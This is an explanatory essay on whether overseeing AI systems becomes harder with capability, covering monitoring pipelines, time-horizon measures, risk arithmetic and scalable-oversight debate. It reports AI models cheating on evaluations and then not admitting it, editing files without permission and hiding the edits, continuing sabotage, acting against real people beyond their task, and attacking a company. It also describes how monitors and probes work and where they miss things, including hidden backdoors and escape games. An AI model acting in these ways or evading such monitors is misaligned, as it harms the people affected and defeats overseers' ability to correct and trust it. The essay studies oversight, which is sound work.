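# Does overseeing AI systems get harder as they become more capable?

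## What does overseeing an AI system involve, and what makes it a burden?

Overseeing an AI system means finding out how it behaves and stepping in when it does something its developer or user did not intend. The companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this work on their own products. Outside bodies also test some of these models. They include the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what models can do.

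When a model only answered questions, an overseer could read the answers. Many models now run as agents, which work through a long series of steps on their own and use tools to do things like browse the web or write and run code. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will behave as intended. Several incidents in 2026 showed that they sometimes do not. Whether the work of oversight has to grow as models become more capable depends on what counts as oversight and how capability is measured, so both need to be settled first.

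### Three jobs, four places to look

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI's summary of a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents.

Auditors want to know both what a model can do and what it tends to do. The simplest test is to make a harmful request and see whether the model refuses. Red-teamers try to get round the refusal with role-play, misleading instructions or persistence. Auditors also build honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains that short tests no longer suffice because a model may respond well at first but badly once a user has slowly shifted the context.

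Monitoring happens while the model works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier agent reviews the actions and reasoning of another, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. How well this can work depends partly on the monitorability of the system under review, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The problems a monitor looks for include mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

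After something has gone wrong, investigators reconstruct what the agent did and why. They can only use the records that somebody kept.

All three jobs draw on the same four sources of evidence, which AISI calls oversight surfaces:

- **Internal activations** are the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. People cannot read them directly, but researchers train small classifiers, known as probes, to pick out patterns in them.
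- **Chain of thought** is the text that a model writes while it works on a task. Overseers can read it like any other text.
- **External actions** are the things an agent does to the world outside it, such as editing a file or sending a payment.
- **Inter-agent communication** is the traffic between agents that work together.

AISI judges that current oversight techniques mostly work on today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to erode. Taylor and colleagues found many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable weakening by December 2026.

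### One agent, one task

In a hypothetical example, a software company asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly test of its billing program keeps failing, and to fix the fault. The agent reads the code, runs the test and discovers that the test needs a database the agent doesn't have permission to open. It then finds an engineer's password in a configuration file and uses it to log in. It repairs the fault, passes the password to a second agent that will rerun the tests, and reports that the job is done.

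An auditor might have found this behaviour weeks earlier by staging a similar task, planting a password, and counting how often the model used it. Her result would hold for the situations she thought to stage, and would be less reliable if the model recognised the test.

A monitor has the agent's actual trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of its reasoning and actions on the task. The chain of thought may well contain the plan before the agent carries it out, such as "this password should give access". The action log is of limited help because a login with a valid password looks like an engineer at work, and AISI notes that action monitoring covers what a model does but not how it reasons. A probe on the activations might fire at the login, but it would give no explanation. The message to the second agent is the only evidence that the password was passed on.

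NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* details the monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026. Probes screen most activity first, and OpenAI has tuned them to flag too much rather than too little. A random 5% of what the probes let through also goes to further review. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to a reviewing model, which examines recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up room in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in isolation to check the evidence. In the billing case, a check at the end of the turn would probably catch the borrowed password after the login,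 soon enough to limit the damage but not to prevent it.

The investigator starts later still, perhaps when the engineer notices a login he didn't make. The investigator wants to know where else the password went and whether the agent had done this on earlier tasks. If the company stored only the agent's actions, the investigator can establish that the login happened but will struggle to tell whether the agent had registered that it lacked permission.

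### What counts as the burden

Every step in that story costs somebody something. The oversight burden of a model is the effort it takes to keep residual risk, the expected harm that remains after overseers have done their work, at or below a chosen level. Write R(c, e) for the residual risk from a model of capability c under oversight effort e. For a tolerated level of risk r, the burden is then

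B(c, r) = the smallest e for which R(c, e) ≤ r.

The claim that oversight gets harder as models improve means that the burden of oversight (B) rises with capability (c) while the tolerated risk (r) stays fixed. The condition on r matters because anyone can keep the burden low by tolerating more risk.

Suppose a developer's agents make ten serious unauthorised moves a year, and its monitors catch nine of them. The developer can tolerate the one that gets through. The next year, the agents make forty such moves. The monitors still catch 90%, so four get through, and the developer would need monitors that catch 97.5% to get back to one. The burden of oversight has increased, even if the developer spends no more on monitors. People at the company may not feel more worried either, unless one of the four moves does visible harm.

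The burden of oversight differs from the effort a developer puts in, and both differ from the concern it states. Effort is the easiest of the three to observe. In a rare disclosure, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported in November 2026 that documented workweeks on safety and alignment research rose by 77% from January to September, through new hires and researchers who moved from other work. Growth picked up significantly after the company responded to a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The figure covers safety and alignment research in general, not oversight alone, and it doesn't show whether the need grew by 77%. OpenAI may have been doing too little in January, or may still be doing too little. The timing suggests that effort followed the incident at least as much as it followed any steady assessment of the need.

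The concern a company expresses about AI is tied even more loosely to the burden of oversight. A company may express more concern after an accident or while a legislature debates new rules. It may also express none because it hasn't noticed the burden growing. AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. The burden can also fall without any change in stated concern, as when a company switches to a cheaper monitor that works just as well.

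The burden is hard to measure directly, and the tools for measuring it are new. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) proposes measuring how well monitors perform and using the results to work out how much monitoring, and what kind, is needed to use a powerful agent safely. The answer will depend on the setting as well as the model. According to AISI's primer, potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task. The same model is therefore much more of a burden to oversee inside a bank's payment system than in a sealed test environment, and a fair comparison between an old model and a new one has to hold the setting fixed.

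Part of the effort of overseeing an AI system is the computing needed to run monitors and to store and process the data they read. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the records becomes impractically expensive, and that other firms hold some of the data and do not share it. Automated review in real time adds further computing and engineering costs.

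Staff attention is scarcer than compute, since people have to review what the monitors flag. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

Delay and forgone use are easy to leave out of the burden of oversight, because no one is billed for them. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, beyond the remit of their task, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams then tightened the agents' internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. Most evaluation work could resume around the start of October. The burden included weeks of lost testing as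 well as those teams' hours.

Counting forgone use as part of the burden also lets the definition cover models, if there are any, whose risk no amount of monitoring can bring down to the chosen level. The burden is then the value of everything the developer gives up by restricting the model or leaving it switched off. Nobody has a good way to measure the different parts of the burden in a common unit, so a claim that "the burden doubled" nearly always refers to one part.

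### How researchers measure capability

Answering the other half of the question requires a scale for capability. Benchmark scores are an awkward choice, because a test that separates this year's models may be trivial for next year's. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced an alternative called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't indicate how long the model itself takes.

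Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. People with the right expertise do the tasks against the clock. Each model attempts each task around eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time t, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)).

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the exponent is zero, so t₅₀ = 2^(a/b). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If each doubling of task length cut the log-odds of success by 0.6 (an illustrative value), the 80% horizon would be about a fifth of the 50% one. The 80% horizon is often more informative for oversight, because someone has to check everything a model does if it fails half the time.

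Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for a run of well-known models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | model behind the original ChatGPT | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last row is much less reliable than the others. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives three reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The task suite has few very long tasks, METR more often had to guess how long those take humans, and the newest models solve nearly everything in the suite.

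The horizon's growth rate is better established than any single value. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate and eightfold at the four-month rate. For cyber tasks, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at eight months at most, but that estimate covers only models released up to October 2025.

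Two re-analyses from late 2026 help to show how reliable the measure is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The post could not test whether METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also alter the doubling time.

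Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were scarcely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and o1 in the table falls between 2 and 30 minutes, so the straight line on METR's chart overstates progress in that period.

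METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse where success takes judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Designing evaluations is oversight work, so that failure limits how much of the auditing people can currently hand over to models.

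Real work is messier than a test suite. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two to four hours or slightly less, well short of the 12 hours that METR estimated for a model released in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about present abilities. He is right about the current level, but OpenAI's data and METR's both show improvement, and OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. The time horizon is useful for ranking models and following a trend, but it is a poor guide to how many hours of real work a company can safely leave to an agent.

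## Why would a more capable model need more oversight?

An AI model does damage only when it does something bad and nobody stops it in time. The same split underlies Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview. In it, the company separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Adding the amount of work the model does, and the damage that a successful attempt causes, gives a product of four factors:

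expected harm = N × p × m × h.

The residual risk is N × p × m × h, where N is the number of tasks people give the model, p is the rate of bad actions per task, m is the share of bad actions that oversight misses, and h is the average harm from a missed one. Bad actions include both blunders and deliberate breaches of the rules. Anthropic leaves honest mistakes out of its assessment, but they are counted here because a database deleted by mistake is still lost. Overseers mostly work on reducing m.

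### A better-behaved model that does more harm

Suppose a company replaces its agent with a more capable one. The new model misbehaves half as often per task, so staff trust it with ten times as much work. They also give it wider permissions, so each undetected misbehavior does twice the damage. These numbers are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate of bad actions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
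| Bad actions | 10 | 50 |
| Missed, if oversight misses 20% | 2 | 10 |
| Harm per missed action | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Expected harm | 2 units | 20 units |

Expected harm rises tenfold even though the model has improved. To bring it back to two units, the company must catch all but one of the fifty bad actions, which means cutting the share it misses from 20% to 2%.

That doesn't have to take ten times the effort per task. If two monitors each miss 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%, and with a third they miss less than 1%. But monitors built on similar models may well miss the same things, so each extra monitor probably helps less than that. Each monitor also has ten times as many tasks to read.

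In this example, the whole increase in harm comes from the extra work. If the new model had done only the old 10,000 tasks, it would have taken five bad actions, one of them missed, and caused two units of harm, the same as before. The lower rate of bad actions and the greater harm from each missed one cancel out. A sceptic could fairly say that this company's problem is how much it uses AI, and that capability has little to do with it.

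Companies give models more work because the models have become able to do it, which weakens the objection. A company that stayed at 10,000 tasks for safety's sake would lose the value of the other 90,000, and that loss is part of the burden of oversight.

How much oversight is needed also depends on whose tolerance for harm sets the limit. Harm per task is the same in both columns, so a company that accepts a little harm in exchange for each task has no reason to catch a larger share. People outside the company who bear the harm and get none of the benefit would care about total harm.

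### How capability acts on each factor

Use of AI models is growing fast, at least inside the companies that build them. AISI's leaders told the British prime minister in a letter that the average OpenAI researcher directs agent work equal to nearly six eight-hour days every day, roughly twelve times the half a day or so at the start of the year. AISI published the letter on 30 November 2026, and the business news site Inc. Russia reported on it. Capability can't explain all of the growth, since cheaper computing and new working habits would also increase use.

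A more capable model may be less likely to do something bad at any given step, but people give it tasks with more steps. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something bad at each step, it will do so in about 1% of 100-step tasks and nearly 10% of 1,000-step tasks. If the risk per step were halved, the agent would still do something bad in about 5% of the 1,000-step tasks.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found both tendencies in coding agents. They set the agents 30 programming tasks, from a small program for reading data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together. The researchers treated the gap between the two scores as a measure of gaming the tests.

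Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gap grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code, though code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The measure also does not distinguish cheating from honest failure. One agent cheated by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, while others built features that worked separately but failed when combined.

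An overseer who relied on the visible tests would have missed both, because nearly every agent passed those tests. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers fall back on such tests when agents write more code than anyone can review. Longer work therefore raises the rate of bad actions and the share of them that overseers miss. That share may also rise for other reasons, including a widening gap in ability between overseer and model. Taylor and colleagues found that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

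The harm from an action that overseers miss depends on what the model has access to and how skilfully it can use it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how quickly that skill has grown. AISI built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and told models to take control of the network's research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

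AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models had also been told to attack, so the result doesn't measure how often they would do so unasked. It does suggest that even if GPT-5.6 Sol's successors overstepped only as often as it does, an attempt that oversight missed could do far more damage. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

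### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April, applies the argument to a real system. An aligned model behaves as its developer intends, and on essentially every dimension Anthropic could measure, Mythos Preview was "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Yet Anthropic also believed that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released ...".

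Anthropic explains how both could be true by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but her clients can still be in more danger, because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more dangerous parts of the mountain.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same holds for models. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly. It often works in ways unfamiliar to ordinary users, which makes a casual check less useful. And because it usually does well, people have a reason to give it more freedom and watch it less. If they do, they miss a larger share of its bad actions, even if the model behaves no differently and hides nothing.

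The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues briefly that more capable models can do more harm if they fail, then quotes the mountaineering analogy as the longer version of the argument. The analogy matters because it also covers the harder climbs. Anthropic investigated the increase in incidents and attributed it mainly to wider use of the model.

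Some of the incidents were ordinary recklessness. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a rarer and more worrying case, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes wouldn't appear in the version history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all involving versions that predated some of its most effective training.

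The card is not entirely consistent about how well those early versions behaved. Anthropic says in one passage that they were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous top model, but in another it attributes a smaller part of the rise in incidents to their slightly worse behaviour. Outside testers also found that Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 when placed partway through a task in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine AI safety research. The later of two test versions continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, against 3% for Opus 4.6. Neither result overturns the claim that the final model was better aligned overall, but a model that behaves better on average can still behave worse in particular situations.

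In its risk assessment, Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from misalignment was very low, but higher than for previous models, even though it considers this model its best behaved. Its monitoring and alignment testing had also improved since Opus 4.6. If the risk rose despite better oversight, keeping it at its old level would have required still more oversight. This is a company's judgement about its own product, and Anthropic does not quantify the factors behind it.

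### Do abler models misbehave less often?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measures how often models take bad actions in cyber tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, and it may hack only within set limits. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor reviewed the reasoning and actions in each run, and AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

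AISI tested five models in 475 runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

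AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased, and concluded that the way a developer trains a model matters a great deal. The figures are consistent with this, since both Anthropic models cheated less than any of the three OpenAI models. The differences within each company are small enough to be chance, because with 475 runs, a rate of about 12% has a margin of error of roughly three points. But five models from the same year cover a narrow range of capability, so the study could easily have missed a slow trend in either direction.

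Studies of coding tasks give mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used tasks that models could pass only by cheating, and more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated 54% of the time on one version of the test, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less, but could not rule out that the cheating had shifted to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives some support to that possibility. It compared eight models on twenty tasks and found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. It also found that recent Claude models no longer showed problems that users had reported in earlier ones.

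If models cheat more on tasks that are harder for them, a more capable model can cheat less on any fixed test but just as often in use, because people give better models harder work. It is also uncertain how well cheating rates on tests predict those in ordinary work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, identifies this as the main open question. Models can game their tasks, but it is unclear whether they would do so under natural conditions.

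The lack of a trend in AISI's results does not show that the burden of oversight is holding steady. AISI notes that the consequences of cheating could grow even at a constant rate, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. In the invented company, expected harm would have risen twentyfold even if the rate had stayed at 1 in 1,000. But AISI measured how often models attempted to cheat in one kind of test, not how much work people give them or how much harm a missed attempt causes, so its rates alone cannot show that the burden is rising either.

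The study does contain evidence on how hard cheating is to catch. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't help either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

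AISI believes that cheating has not inflated its published capability results, because its staff review the transcripts by hand. This review adds to the burden of oversight and delays results. Cheating can also spoil an evaluation entirely, and it significantly affected METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

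### When would the burden fall?

Many agent failures are simple mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file or misreading a request, and more capable models make fewer of them. Anthropic tested this with simulated tasks in which time pressure encouraged destructive shortcuts. Mythos Preview took such shortcuts 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily in another 0.5%, the best result of any model in the comparison. It also showed less than half as much deception-related behaviour as Opus 4.6. Its written reasoning predicted its actions better than earlier models' reasoning did, which makes it easier to monitor.

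A developer that releases a stronger agent can usually use an equally strong model to monitor it, and that monitor may catch things its predecessor missed. Monitoring also appears to have room to improve. When Anthropic let one of its monitors reason before giving a verdict, the share it caught rose from 70% to 93% in a test on runs where Mythos Preview had completed a hidden side task. Results improved on most of the other tests, though not all. The underlying model was the same, so the gain came from the extra reasoning, but a more capable model would plausibly add to it.

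These gains would lower the burden under a definite condition. Write N′, p′, m′ and h′ for the new model's values, where m′ is the share of bad actions that the same total oversight effort would now miss. If the old model sat exactly at the tolerated level of risk, the burden falls when

(N′/N) × (p′/p) × (m′/m) × (h′/h) < 1.

A firm that uses an agent to sort invoices could well meet this condition. The number of invoices and the agent's permissions stay the same after an upgrade, so the first and last ratios are 1. If the new agent makes half as many errors and the new monitor misses half as large a share of them, the product of the ratios is a quarter, and the firm can cut back on oversight. Many everyday uses of AI are probably similar.

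For the company with ten times the tasks and twice the harm, the rate of bad actions multiplied by the share missed must fall more than twentyfold before the burden drops. If the missed share stayed at 20%, the rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 20,000. That is possible, but developers can't count on steady progress. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse on alignment than Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

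Confirming that a bad action is rare also takes many test runs. If the action never appears in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without the bad action, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000. Developers can save on monitoring a better-behaved model, but they may use part of the savings to show that it is better behaved.

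All of these sums need a value for h, but developers know far less about the actions they miss than about the ones they catch. Estimating h from the caught actions is accurate only if the missed ones are about as harmful. Sometimes the missed ones are less harmful. For example, Anthropic's monitoring flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but never brought them to researchers' attention, probably because a later filter focused on more serious risks. If a capable model hid its worst actions best, the missed actions would be more harmful than the caught ones, and the estimate of h would be too low. The developer could not detect this error from a high overall catch rate.

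## Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger model?

The share of bad actions that oversight misses depends partly on who is overseeing. A developer's newest model is often more capable than its overseer, which may be an older AI system or a person reading work outside their expertise. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. Most of these methods rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to check that the result is 8,051 takes less time than finding those two factors by hand.

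### Where checking is easier, and where it isn't

A weaker overseer can supervise a stronger model most reliably when the output is a formal proof. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones, however much more capable the prover is.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very hard mathematics, found that three models did better at checking than at solving, even without such a program. Each model reviewed the steps of its own solutions and judged a larger share of them correctly than it had written correctly. That standard is easy to meet, because a model could match its success rate at writing steps just by approving all of them.

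Passing a test is weaker evidence than a proof because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, as the hidden tests in SpecBench showed. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a checker: it must track the truth, require far less effort than doing the work, and stay reliable when a model trains against it. The paper argues that only formal domains have such checkers, namely proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges fail the third condition once the training pressure is strong enough.

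Open-ended research has no such checker. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that carries out a social science project. Many of its choices have several defensible answers, and it must follow rules that the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished project directly.

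A long code change has some of the same difficulty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of code that works or fails depending on which version of a library the production system runs. A reviewer could read every line of the change without learning which version that is.

Checking an answer is not always easier for a model than producing one, even for plain facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at verifying facts than at producing them only after enough exposure to those facts in training. It also cites work on other tasks where models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

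### Oversight as a game

How far behind can an overseer fall before it stops being useful? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this by treating oversight as a game. A "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each model receives an Elo rating, the system that chess uses, for each role. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

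P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A 200-point lead gives it 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They propose that skill at a game depends on general ability in three phases. Below some level, a model can't play at all, so small improvements don't help. In the middle phase, each point of general ability adds a fixed number of points of game skill. Above a higher level, the model plays as well as the game allows, as any competent adult does at noughts and crosses. A simple counting game with a known best strategy showed all three phases.

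They then studied four games that are more like oversight. The last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a model 400 points above it in general ability, with the best number of intermediate steps (explained below).

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
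| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a role-played AI from escaping | The Guard improves, the Houdini barely does | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. An overseer playing at random in the other games would almost never win, so Debate's higher rate is little evidence that it works better.

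The Houdini improved steeply in Backdoor Code because stronger models more often managed to write a fault that worked. A working fault was no more likely to get past the reviewer when a stronger model had written it.

These percentages are at best a rough guide to the share of harmful attempts that oversight misses, not an estimate of how often oversight fails in a real company. The Houdini tries to win every game because the researchers told it to, whereas a deployed agent attempts something harmful in a small share of its tasks. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the figures for 400 points come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, which assumes that neither side reaches a plateau. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

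The overseer's situation is artificial too. In Wargames, a third model narrates what happens and decides whether the escape worked, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans. A reviewer could also avoid ever losing that game by flagging every program, but a company would soon switch off a monitor that did this. Real overseers have advantages that the games leave out, including limits on the agent's permissions and several chances to catch the same agent.

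### One large gap or several small ones

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Each step is easier because the capability gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed.

In an invented example, the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally strong, and loses one point of that advantage for each point the Houdini is stronger. The total gap to cross is 400 points.

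| Steps | Gap per step | Guard's lead | Chance per step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best. With more, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Writing A for the advantage at equal strength, D for the total gap and n for the number of steps, the last column is

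P(n) = [1 + 10^(−(A − D/n)/400)]^(−n).

This agrees with the formula that Engels and colleagues derive for games in which both sides gain one point of skill per point of general ability. Instead of the example's A, they use the difference in game skill between the first Guard and the final Houdini. That difference is D − A, which here is zero, and substituting it into their formula gives this one.

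Nested oversight helps in the example, but 58% is still a poor success rate, and most of the safety has to come from the game itself favouring the overseer. For two steps to succeed 99% of the time, the Guard's advantage at equal strength would have to be about 1,120 points, enough to beat an equally capable opponent in roughly 998 games out of 1,000. A single step would already succeed 98.4% of the time with that advantage. If the Guard has no advantage against an equal, splitting the gap lowers the success rate.

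The calculation also treats the steps as independent. In practice, a flaw that one overseer misses could affect its successor, which then has to judge the next model.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is one way to help the overseer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue opposite sides of a question while a weaker judge, human or machine, decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down to the point they disagree on. For the long code change, one model defends the code and the other attacks it. Their disagreement narrows from the whole program to one function, then to one library call, and finally to the library's version number, which a person can look up.

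In theory, debate saves the judge a great deal of time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a debater who writes out every step of a computation and an opponent who points to one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step. The judge must read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, where s is the number of elementary operations, or about 23 bits for a million operations. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, who always find an error if there is one.

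Real models can detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, a fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose one debater argues that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into five ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the five claims is false but can't tell which, and so can't point the judge to the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early experiments as well as in theory.

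Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, changes the opponent's task. The prover splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge.

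The prover is rewarded in proportion to the error it correctly identifies. If one of the five claims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a one-in-five chance of being false. The claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a fifth, and by a twenty-fifth if this happens again in the next round. The prover therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

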